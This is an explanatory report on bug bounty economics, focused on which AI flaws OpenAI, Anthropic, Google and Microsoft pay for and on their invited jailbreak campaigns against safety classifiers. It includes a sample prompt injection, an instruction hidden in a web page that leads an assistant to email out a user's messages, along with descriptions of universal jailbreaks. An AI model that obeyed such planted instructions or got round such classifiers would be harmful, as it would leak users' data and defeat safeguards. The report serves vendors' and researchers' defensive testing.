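The increase was also expensive. Google's monthly spending, estimated by multiplying the number of bugs by the average reward, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. Even if the higher rewards brought in all 13 additional bugs a month, Google paid about $148,000 more for them, or roughly $11,500 each. That is far above the average reward of $4,175, because Google also paid the new rates for bugs it would have received at the old ones. Whether $11,500 is a good price depends on the harm those bugs could have done, which nobody has measured.

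### Designing the reward table

A vendor can limit this extra cost by raising only the rewards for the flaws it most wants to hear about, as Google did. Most reward tables already rise sharply with severity. In Walshe and Simpson's data, the average payout was $225 for a low-severity flaw, $786 for medium, $2,610 for high and $7,924 for critical, so each average was at least three times the one below it.

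The highest advertised rewards may have little effect, since hunters discount them. The security company Sophos offered up to $80,000 for flaws in one of its Windows products in 2025. It received seven valid reports and paid $9,600 in total, with no reward above $2,000, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. The full $80,000 was for taking over a machine remotely without the user clicking on anything. Perhaps the product had no such flaw, or perhaps nobody thought the search was worth the time. The vendor pays nothing when a reward goes unclaimed, but it can't tell from that which explanation is right.

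Vendors also choose between fixed sums and ranges. A fixed sum is easy to predict and leaves less to argue about. A range lets the vendor pay more for a worse flaw of the same type, but the finder has to guess how much her report will earn. Google posts maximum rewards, and its reviewers adjust the amount for factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Some vendors add a percentage bonus to the reward for a good report. Suppose a finder values her time at $50 an hour and needs four extra hours to build a reliable demonstration. A 15% bonus covers the $200 cost if the base reward is above about $1,333. For flaws that earn less, the bonus doesn't justify the work, which may suit a vendor whose engineers can understand those flaws without much help.

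A loyalty bonus, which pays more to hunters with a record in the program, is harder to judge. Maillart's results suggest that veterans eventually run out of bugs they can find, so a vendor might do better to spend the money on newcomers. At Google, though, veterans contributed a lot to the increase in valuable bugs. A loyalty bonus probably works best when the product changes often, because new code gives veterans something new to examine.

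### What exploit brokers pay

An exploit broker buys working attacks and resells them. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bug bounties, but for a much narrower range of flaws. Trail of Bits similarly put the price at up to millions of dollars for the right flaw and buyer.

Walshe and Simpson, by contrast, say that hackers might sell reports on criminal markets for about as much as a bounty pays. The two claims may be about different kinds of flaws. Sridhar and Ng cite Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as saying that prices depend on what a criminal can do with the flaw. Flaws in social media sites mostly yield stolen logins, which sell for little, while a flaw in a bank's systems can give access to accounts with money in them.

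Flaws in AI services are hard to place on this scale. Saved chats can contain trade secrets or material for blackmail, which would make an account takeover valuable to some buyers. But a developer can fix a flaw in its own servers for everyone at once, whereas a flaw in a phone stays exploitable until the owner installs an update. Brokers would probably pay less for a server flaw because it could stop working overnight.

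A vendor may not have to match a broker's price. For finders who refuse on moral grounds to sell to a broker, a higher bounty competes only with other bounties and ordinary paid work.

### Noise and waiting

Higher rewards can also attract bad reports, which the vendor's staff still have to read. If someone values their time at $10 an hour and can write a careless report in three minutes, the report costs them 50 cents. It is worth sending if it has more than a 0.1% chance of earning a $500 reward, or more than a 0.01% chance of earning a $5,000 reward.

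Sophos has paid for 19% of the submissions to its public program since late 2017 (1,343 of 7,091). Sridhar and Ng report that public programs on HackerOne receive about ten times as many invalid reports as private ones, but engage only 3.5 times as many hackers. A vendor can therefore reduce invalid reports by limiting who can take part, but it then loses reports from customers who happen to find a serious flaw.

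The number of first-time reporters did not rise after Google raised its rewards in July 2024, which gives some reassurance that higher rewards need not attract more bad reports. But this was before AI tools that write plausible reports in seconds became widespread. Wang and colleagues also counted only bugs that had passed triage, so their data would not show a rise in bad reports from existing participants.

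A finder who expects rewards to rise may also hold a flaw back, leaving users exposed in the meantime. If she could get $6,500 today and expects $30,000 next month, waiting earns her more on average unless there is more than a 78% chance that someone else reports the flaw or the vendor fixes it first.

Some economists have proposed rewards that rise until someone reports a bug. In the scheme that Maillart and colleagues describe, the reward starts at a base amount and grows steadily. Suppose it starts at $1,000 and grows by $100 a week. At the start, a finder gains by waiting a week if the risk of losing the bug in that time is below about 9%. After ten weeks the reward is $2,000 and another week adds only 5%, so she gains by waiting only if the risk is below about 5%. Competition between finders limits hoarding, but least for flaws that nobody else is likely to find.

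Retroactive pay reduces the incentive to delay a report in the hope of a higher reward. If a vendor promises to top up recent rewards after any increase, a finder loses nothing by reporting a little early. The top-ups cost money and can't produce more reports from the people who receive them, because those people have already reported. They are useful because they lead other finders to expect the same treatment next time.

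A bounty may pay someone who has already used the flaw. In 2022 Sophos paid a pseudonymous researcher $20,000 for a flaw in its products, and later found that attackers had been exploiting it before the report arrived. Sophos could not establish a connection between the researcher and the attackers. If there was one, a larger reward would only have paid more to someone who had already profited from the flaw, although Sophos still learned of it.

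### Anthropic's and OpenAI's security bounties

Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy separates core from non-core flaws and specifies one amount, $100. Anthropic may pay this at its discretion for reports that lead it to document a security risk, and for flaws that another company fixes with Anthropic coordinating.

Several of the rules affect how much a finder can expect to earn. If one underlying problem causes several vulnerabilities, Anthropic pays a single bounty. It also warned finders that it was already working on a broad fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, and would probably close new reports about them as duplicates. The warning is discouraging, but it spares finders some unpaid work.

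Anthropic treats a feature in beta or research preview as non-core for the first month after release. OpenAI, by contrast, pays a bonus for flaws in recent features. Both policies make sense given the early rush that Maillart and colleagues found. New features tend to have many easy bugs. A company can either avoid paying top rates for bugs its staff would soon find, or pay extra to learn of them before attackers do.

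In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. It also ran a promotion until the end of April that doubled rewards for one type of access-control flaw, from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*.

The second step came in November 2026. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The maximum base reward for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to about $172,000.

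One of OpenAI's examples is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward would go from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, which stresses that the amounts are illustrative. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, and says that the finder in the $171,925 example is in the top loyalty tier. Dividing that total by the base and the two known multipliers leaves 1.15 for loyalty. The same three multipliers also reproduce the account-takeover example:

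| Step | One-click account takeover | Exceptional critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Recent feature (× 1.30) | $39,000 | $130,000 |
| High-quality report (× 1.15) | $44,850 | $149,500 |
| Top loyalty tier (× 1.15) | $51,577 | $171,925 |

Most of the increase in the first example comes from the base reward, which is 4.6 times the old reward. The bonuses then multiply the base by 1.72. A newcomer who writes an excellent report about an older feature would get at most $34,500, assuming the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing.

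OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and promised to pay the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. If OpenAI would do the same again, someone who expects another increase within a few weeks has less reason to delay reporting a flaw.

Before the increase, payments could be far below the maximum. Punto Informatico reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, when the maximum was $100,000.

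Google tripled its top reward and left the lowest rewards unchanged, while OpenAI kept its top base reward and raised the ranges beneath it. OpenAI's approach may appeal to hunters who doubt they will ever find a critical flaw. But Google's strongest results were for its most important systems, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a vendor pays four times as much for a medium-severity flaw. If the overall elasticity of 0.2 applied, a fourfold reward would bring in about 60% more valid reports, and OpenAI would pay out more than six times as much in total.

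### How to tell whether OpenAI's increase worked

Measuring the effect of higher rewards requires counting the distinct, valid flaws reported at each severity level before and after November 2026, using the same rating rules throughout. A rise in the total number of reports would not be enough. If OpenAI's reviewers became stricter once each rating carried a higher reward, the published reward ranges would overstate the real increase in rewards.

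The number of critical flaws reported will probably be small. OpenAI has rewarded about a dozen vulnerabilities a month. If 8.5% of them are critical, the proportion Walshe and Simpson found on HackerOne, OpenAI would expect about one critical flaw a month, or six in half a year, without raising rewards. Chance would produce nine or more about 15% of the time, so a 50% rise over six months would be weak evidence that higher rewards had worked.

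OpenAI also changed several things at once. Along with the new rewards, it announced a security sprint in which researchers from the startup Cathedral Systems would use OpenAI's models to search for vulnerabilities. If they find flaws first, outsiders will have fewer left to report, and the bounty could look less effective than it is. Better AI tools for hunters would make it look more effective. Comparing the bounty with an OpenAI program whose rewards stayed the same would help isolate the effect of higher rewards, as it did at Google, though hunters might move between the two programs.

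The bonus for recent features makes the count even harder to interpret, because new features produce a burst of easy finds whatever the reward. More informative measures would include results for older features, separate figures for newcomers and veterans, and staff hours spent on invalid reports for each valid one.

The hardest thing to establish is whether OpenAI would have found the same flaws anyway. Wang and colleagues don't answer this question even for Google. OpenAI could get a partial answer by checking how long each reported flaw had been in its code and whether its own staff and models had already examined that code. A critical flaw that a year of internal testing had missed would be much better evidence that the higher rewards help than one that a hunter reported the day after a launch.

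## Which AI flaws programs pay for and which they refuse

OpenAI pays its higher rewards only for the kinds of flaw that its program accepts. In the expected-value model, s is the chance that a report is in scope, and AI companies have set it at or near zero for many kinds of model misbehavior. They usually pay for flaws that let an attacker reach someone else's data or account, and usually refuse those that only make a model produce bad text.

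### A survey of 264 AI vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, provide the broadest evidence on what programs cover. They took 264 companies from nine lists of AI products that the research company Gartner keeps for corporate buyers. They looked for each company's rules for reporting flaws on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines.

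About 40% of the vendors ran a bounty, and 16% ran a disclosure program without rewards. Another 21 (8%) gave little more than a contact address. The researchers found no reporting channel for the remaining 96 (36%). They may have missed a few, but anyone trying to report a flaw who checked the same places would have missed them too.

Companies with the best-known products are more likely to have a reporting channel. Only 8% of generative model providers lacked one, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that these platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot on the open web.

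Just 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 into three profiles: proactive, silent and restrictive. The table breaks down the proactive and restrictive vendors further:

| Profile | Vendors | Approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive, active supporters | 9 | Invite AI reports and explain what qualifies | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic |
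| Proactive, integrationists | 29 | Add AI products or flaws to their existing lists | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
| Proactive, back channel | 8 | Take AI reports by a separate, unpaid route | OpenAI, GitHub, Dropbox |
| Silent | 115 | Take reports but don't mention AI | Cursor, Zoom, Samsung |
| Restrictive, no channel | 96 | Offer no way to report | – |
| Restrictive, AI excluded | 7 | Refuse AI reports | Tripadvisor, Skroutz, Nubank |

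The label "restrictive" is slightly misleading, because only seven of those 103 vendors had considered AI flaws and refused them. About four in five of all the vendors either had no reporting channel or had one with no mention of AI, so a finder is much more likely to encounter no stated policy on AI flaws than a refusal.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had such a policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. A finder can't count on this before she starts, though, whereas a plain refusal would save her the work. In the earlier example, a $5,000 reward returned $630 on average when she put the chance of acceptance at 60%. If the vendor's silence lowers her estimate to 30%, the average falls to $315, for 20 hours of work that she values at $1,000.

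The vendors that mentioned AI also wrote fuller rules. Of these vendors, 88% defined which systems were in scope, compared with 49% of the others, and 65% gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31%. They were often large companies with years of experience handling reports, so mentioning AI probably didn't cause the fuller rules.

The first AI-related rule that Piao and colleagues found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023 and at least twenty did so in 2024. The researchers followed these changes until August 2025, and OpenAI and Google have both opened new programs since then.

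### What the policies accept

Piao and colleagues found 140 mentions of specific AI flaws in the policies and counted how often vendors put each type in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization (doing things without permission) | 8 | 0 |
| Authentication (getting past a login) | 2 | 0 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Supply chain (flaws in components from others) | 4 | 1 |
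| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (planting bad training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Inference (deducing private facts from a model) | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial example (an input altered to fool a model) | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
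| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (invented facts or actions) | 1 | 6 |
| Other | 3 | 4 |

Vendors accepted the first six types, which describe a security breach without naming an AI technique, in 29 of 32 mentions. They accepted the next seven, which are attacks on models, in 40 of 58 mentions, and the last five, which mostly concern model outputs, in 25 of 50.

These numbers partly reflect how vendors word their rules. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant hand over a stranger's files, one company may list the flaw as prompt injection and another may list the same flaw as data access. The label "harmful or insecure output" is also broad. It covers offensive answers, but also security problems such as "insecure output handling", which Glean, a company in the sample, lists next to data theft. The ten acceptances therefore don't mean that ten vendors pay for offensive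 answers.

The counts are also small. Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, and one new policy from a large developer would change the rules for many finders.

Researchers' earnings depend more on which AI flaws a program accepts than on whether it sets special rewards for them. Piao and colleagues found public rewards for AI flaws in only 33 bounties. Twenty of these used the same reward table for AI flaws as for ordinary ones. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less, perhaps because their operators thought AI flaws were easier to find or less damaging. None of the 33 offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst kind of ordinary flaw.

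### The harms that reach the news

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on media reports. They matched about 320 incidents to 47 of the vendors. Content problems made up 41% of these incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples, which together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

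This comparison can't show that vendors have their priorities wrong. Journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults people than about a security hole that engineers quietly closed. A count of incidents also gives an embarrassing answer the same weight as the theft of a million customer records. And if bounties work well for security flaws, fewer of them will turn into incidents. Still, finders have little financial reason to look for the harms that the public hears about most.

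### Testing the reasons for refusal

Seven vendors refused some AI flaws because they considered the behavior expected. This is a good reason when the company built the behavior on purpose. For example, ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. In terms written before its 2025 reward increase, OpenAI excluded reports of code running there and explained how to recognize the sandbox, so that finders wouldn't report a normal feature as a security flaw.

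Calling a flaw "expected" is a weaker reason to refuse a report if it only means that the engineers aren't surprised. Someone who trains a model on a bank's past loan decisions can expect it to copy any bias in them, but the applicants never agreed to that. It would be fairer to ask whether the vendor has told the people affected what to expect.

Eight vendors refused reports because the problem had no demonstrable impact, making this the most common reason, and Asana specified "no measurable security impact". Amazon similarly distinguished questions of responsible AI use from problems with a clear effect on security. A security team may well be the wrong group to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is accurate, in which case the vendor should send the report to someone else rather than refuse it. Many harms outside security can be measured, and a vendor that refuses all reports of them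 won't learn how large they are.

AI flaws can be hard to reproduce because models usually choose their words partly at random. An input that triggers a flaw once may not do so again when triage staff try to confirm it. Five vendors, including Meta, gave this as a reason. A finder can help by running the same test many times and reporting how often it succeeds. For some flaws, that rate is the only possible evidence. A single rejected loan application doesn't show bias, for example, but a difference in approval rates across several hundred applications can be reproducible.

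Two vendors said they could not patch the flaw. OpenAI was apparently one of them, since it objected that safety issues aren't discrete bugs. That objection is a serious economic argument against paying for such flaws. In Maillart and colleagues' model, each discovery makes the next one less likely, but if a vendor can't remove a weakness, finders could keep submitting reworded versions of the same attack indefinitely.

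However, a vendor can often reduce the harm from a flaw without removing its cause. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. Google acknowledges that these risks are often inherent to a feature and that disabling it may be the wrong answer, but it still accepts reports so that it can add protections against large-scale misuse. A vendor can also limit what it spends on rewards by paying once for each underlying weakness, however many prompt wordings exploit it.

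Google gave a different reason for refusing jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session. If someone asks for insults and gets them, it is hard to see who was harmed. But the argument fails when the user can use the output outside the session. Malicious code, for example, can infect other people's computers, yet OpenAI's older terms excluded getting a model to write it. OpenAI's private bounty for biology jailbreaks, which it raised to $50,000 in July 2026, suggests that the company thinks some jailbreaks can harm people other than the user.

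Four vendors judged the risk to be low. GitHub said it accepted the risk as a trade-off between security and usability. That decision may be right, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how GitHub estimated the risk and who would bear the harm.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

For its first three years, OpenAI's bounty program directed people who found model problems to a form that offered no payment. The older terms introduced this rule with "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT.", presumably because many finders had missed it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced on March 25, 2026, pays for some reports the security program would have refused.

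According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, every report must show a design or implementation problem in an active OpenAI product that an attacker could use to cause material harm. The finder must be able to reproduce the problem consistently, and any account she uses as a victim must be her own test account. The problem must also have a clear set of steps that would address it. OpenAI explained that it wants to reward bug fixes and can't reward "requests for general product improvements".

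The last condition is the hardest for an outsider to meet because she can't see how the product works inside. If an agent sends email because it followed instructions on a web page, she can suggest that it ask the user for confirmation first. But if a model gives worse advice to some groups of people, she may only be able to suggest better training, which sounds like a general product improvement.

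The program lists three groups of flaws. The first concerns agents, including OpenAI's Atlas browser and its programming agent Codex:

- Text from an attacker hijacks a user's agent and gets it to do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.
- An agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- An agent does something else that is potentially harmful. The finder must show that the harm is plausible and material.

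These rules also cover connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to other services such as email or file storage. A finder who tests such a connection must also follow the other service's terms, so she might have to read several contracts before testing one attack.

The second group covers flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information, such as model outputs that reveal how its models reason. The third covers ways around the company's account controls, such as evading a ban or defeating the checks that stop automated use. Flaws that give someone access to data or features beyond their permissions should be reported to the security program instead.

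The second group mainly protects OpenAI's business. The third matters for public safety, because a ban is of little use if the banned person can return an hour later. But the list doesn't include dangerous or unfair advice, which a finder might expect the word "safety" to cover.

OpenAI leaves jailbreaks to its private campaigns. It also refuses bypasses of its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Its examples are rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw outside the three groups if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has discrete steps to fix it. This lets OpenAI pay for problems it didn't foresee, but finders can't estimate their chances of being paid, so the exception won't persuade many people to start looking.

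OpenAI's safety bug bounty launched with a maximum reward of $7,500, for a high-severity flaw that the finder could reproduce consistently, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI kept discretion over whether to pay and how much. In the first few days it rewarded two flaws, at an average of $500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Rewards in its security program had averaged $590.95 over the previous three months. Two payments are too few to show what the safety program usually pays, but they are a reason not to assume that rewards will be close to the maximum.

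The increase that Pogorelec described in November 2026 was for security bounties. A finder who can hijack an agent and steal data might earn up to $30,000 if OpenAI treats the result as a critical security flaw in a core product. If OpenAI treats it as a safety problem, she would earn at most $7,500, assuming that maximum hasn't changed. She therefore has good reason to stress the stolen data in her report and say less about the model's behavior, though OpenAI's two teams can still move the report to the other program.

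### Google's and Microsoft's terms

Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025. By then it had paid finders more than $430,000 for flaws related to its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google bases the maximum reward on what an attack does and which product it affects. It pays up to $20,000 for a report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps or the AI features in Search, and up to $15,000 if the product is a standard one. For a report of an attack that steals sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in both kinds of product.

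A bonus for exceptional reports can bring the total reward from Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program to $30,000. The program pays up to $5,000 for reports of model theft and attacks that help with phishing, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

News reports disagree about whether Google's program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that it was out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, but SQ Magazine listed it among the attacks Google wants to hear about. The most likely explanation is that Google pays for the harm a prompt injection causes, not for the injection itself. A finder who uses hidden text to make Gemini send her a summary of a user's private emails has stolen data, whereas one who makes it add a stray word to a summary has shown only that the injection works.

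Google does not pay for reports of content problems because it thinks a reward program is the wrong format for them. It asks users to report them through its products' feedback functions instead, and to include the model, the context and other technical details. These functions may not suit someone who studies a problem systematically and has, for example, 400 test results to submit.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays from $250 to $30,000 for flaws in its consumer AI assistant. The reward depends on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. A critical code injection earns $30,000 with a high-quality report but $10,000 with a low-quality one. Rewards for "inference manipulation", one of the few AI-specific types the program lists, run from $250 to $8,000.

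Microsoft pays nothing for low-severity flaws. It began paying for moderate-severity flaws in February 2025, with rewards of up to $5,000, according to eWeek.

Microsoft's bounty program excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It also excludes attacks that reveal the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and cases where a model only appears to run code. Finders can report content problems by selecting "AI derived harm" in Microsoft's reporting portal, but these reports don't usually earn a bounty. Microsoft has built AI products on OpenAI's models, but it tells people who find flaws in those models to report them to OpenAI.

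That last rule could cause trouble for someone who finds a flaw but can't tell whether it is in the model or in Microsoft's software around it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward such reports or disclose which model they use and where to report its flaws.

### Three sample reports

Suppose a finder hides an instruction in a web page about garden furniture. When a user asks an AI assistant to compare prices, the assistant reads the page and sends the user's recent emails to an address the finder controls. She tests the attack on two accounts of her own, and it works in 14 of 20 attempts.

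A second finder gets a chatbot to play a pirate, and it swears at him.

A third finder asks a chatbot to assess 400 invented loan applications, then submits them again with only the applicants' names changed. The chatbot recommends approving 284 in the first set and 232 in the second. A difference this large would almost never happen by chance, so the names seem to affect the chatbot's recommendations.

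The published rules would probably treat the three reports as follows:

| Report | OpenAI's safety program | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft through a web page | Up to $7,500 | Up to $15,000 in the top two tiers | Up to $12,000 as information disclosure |
| Swearing pirate | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Biased loan advice | Nothing, barring an exception | Nothing | Nothing |

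All three companies have a reason to pay the first person who finds this flaw, because an attacker can use it to steal a victim's data and the vendor can do something about it, even if it can't make the model immune to hidden instructions. The reward still depends on how the company classifies the flaw. If Microsoft called it inference manipulation, the maximum would fall from $12,000 to $8,000.

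Refusing a report that a chatbot swore while playing a pirate seems reasonable. The user asked for the character, nobody else saw the swearing, and anyone could produce a hundred similar reports in an afternoon. The vendor might still want to know if the chatbot swore at customers who hadn't asked for it, but one conversation in which a user provoked it is little evidence of that.

The rules work badly for the loan report. This finder did more careful work than the second finder, and a real lender that followed the chatbot's advice could turn down dozens of people because of their names. But the report involves no attacker or break-in, and the finder can't point to one line of code that OpenAI should change. He could argue under OpenAI's exception clause that the flaw leads directly to user harm, but he would still need discrete steps to fix it. Google and Microsoft would most likely treat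 the advice as a content problem and direct him to an unpaid channel.

Programs pay nothing for some potentially serious flaws as well as trivial ones. A finder guided only by payouts would learn to ignore both.

### Bounties for bias

A company can pay for reports of bias if it defines the task narrowly enough. Twitter's 2021 bounty, which Avin and colleagues cite as an early example, covered a single image-cropping algorithm. A finder could test such an algorithm on photographs of two people, swap their positions and count how often it kept each face. The company's staff could then see the result and repeat the test.

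Setting rules is harder for a general chatbot. People disagree about when a difference between groups is unfair, whereas reading someone else's email is a breach whoever the victim is. A bank might want equal approval rates for equally qualified applicants, or it might care more about equal error rates across groups, and a model can pass one test while failing the other.

A vendor would therefore have to choose its measure before finders start work. For example, it could pay for any gap of at least five percentage points across at least 300 pairs of applications that differ only in the name. The gap in the sample report, 13 points across 400 pairs, would qualify. The vendor would also need a rule on duplicates, to decide, for instance, whether to pay a second finder who discovers that the same model treats people differently by postcode. Some companies have started to work this out. Piao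 and colleagues found that some vendors introduced specific rewards for bias in 2024, and the travel company Skyscanner gave finders an example query for testing it.

Companies may also worry about lawsuits. A company that pays for a bias report has acknowledged in writing that its product treats people differently, and someone who later sues could use that record. Security reports carry a similar risk, but companies have had decades to get used to them.

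Avin and colleagues argued for bias and safety bounties partly on the grounds that much of what the public knew about harm from AI came from academics and journalists, who often had limited access to the systems and a hostile relationship with the developers. They also warned that developers should spend more on finding such problems before release and should not use bounties to shift the burden to outsiders. At the time, the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, was also exploring bounties for a broad range of harms.

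### How scope directs finders' effort

When a program refuses a class of flaw, s is zero, so the finder expects no reward and has only the non-cash benefits to weigh against her time and legal risk. If the loan test takes 30 hours, it uses $1,500 of her time at $50 an hour. A professional bounty hunter would probably spend those hours on prompt injection instead, even if she thought biased advice did more harm.

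An academic or a journalist may still run the loan test in order to publish the results. But a company that pays nothing for a class of flaw has less to offer in exchange for silence, so they have less reason to report the bias privately first, and the company may learn of it from a newspaper.

Scope rules also affect what finders do after finding a flaw. Priceline, the travel company, considers AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". This gives a finder with a promising prompt injection a reason to keep working until she can show real damage to a test account. The vendor gets better evidence of severity, but the finder spends more time and may give up on a flaw that a more experienced attacker could use to do serious harm.

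### The case for a narrow scope

Vendors have a strong argument that paying for every offensive answer would cost too much. Suppose people hold a million conversations a day with a chatbot, and one in 10,000 contains something offensive. If users reported every case, paying $100 for each would cost the company $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year. That is more than eight times what Google had paid for all AI-related flaws by October 2025, and most of it might go to repeated examples of a few known weaknesses. Users could also provoke offensive answers on purpose to collect the reward.

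The people who handle security reports have limited time, and deciding whether a joke is offensive takes time away from reports of stolen chats. Security flaws suit a bounty because staff can usually confirm and fix them. Content problems often require a company to weigh conflicting values or retrain a model, and ordinary feedback from thousands of users may be more useful for that than a few paid reports.

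These arguments support refusing to pay for single bad answers, but they don't justify having nowhere to report a pattern of them. Similarly, Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a dedicated channel and share data that would let outside researchers study the harm, though they don't call for bounties on these problems.

The cost argument is also weaker when a finder submits a measured pattern, as in the loan report. Few people will run 800 tests for a chance at a reward, so a vendor that required this kind of evidence would receive far fewer reports than one that paid for every offensive sentence. A vendor that asks for measurements could limit the cost further by setting a fixed budget, a closing date and a list of the harms it wants people to look for. Vendors that pay for jailbreaks already use some of these limits.

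## Invited campaigns and prize contests for jailbreaks

Some developers that reject jailbreak reports in their open programs still pay for them in private campaigns. OpenAI invites researchers to apply for occasional campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks that extract answers about biological threats, but it pays only people it has accepted into its program.

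A campaign avoids several problems with paying for jailbreaks. A company that sets ten questions in advance can test a report by running the prompt and reading ten answers. The company also chooses who takes part, which matters because a successful report about biology may contain information that would help someone make a weapon. It can limit its costs by setting the prizes and a closing date in advance.

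Anthropic's campaigns also test something the company can fix, its classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block one reported bypass in less than three weeks. That weakens OpenAI's old objection that safety issues are not discrete bugs, at least for jailbreaks that a classifier can catch.

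### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard. It already ran an invite-only program for its public models. Experienced security researchers had until August 16 to apply and would hear back in the fall, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Testing the safeguard before release meant Anthropic could fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

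HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an eight-level challenge that Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass every level with a single universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them all with different jailbreaks. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two had used several jailbreaks each. The advertised prizes totaled only $30,000, so Anthropic evidently also paid for near misses or later finishes.

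The payout averaged about $162 per participant, though nearly all of them earned nothing. If each interaction took one minute, the participants spent 5,000 hours on the challenge and earned an average of $11 an hour. Anthropic got a lot of testing for less than the yearly cost of the London engineer in Walshe and Simpson's comparison.

Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for a later invited round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Participants tested unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By March 2026 the company had an ongoing program that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepts applications at any time and gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version.

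The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which Anthropic grades with an internal rubric. A finder therefore knows which questions she has to get answered but not how much a partly successful attack will earn. The program is also meant to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks. Failed attempts are useful for this too, but Anthropic doesn't pay for them.

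### OpenAI's biology campaigns

OpenAI has run a series of similar campaigns, beginning with one for its ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a chat with no earlier messages. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would earn $10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. Applications opened on August 25, 2025, and testing began on September 16. OpenAI wanted applicants with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

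OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. OpenAI's permanent program, which followed that July, pays twice as much and starts with GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

A prize is much harder to win when the jailbreak must work on more questions. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting each answer, independently of the others. It would get every answer in about 11% of attempts at a ten-question test and about 33% of attempts at a five-question test. A finder can try again, but a jailbreak that an attacker would find useful may still fail the test.

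| Campaign | Condition for the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | New universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard | $15,000 |
| HackerOne on Anthropic's 2025 challenge | First to pass eight levels with one jailbreak | $20,000 |
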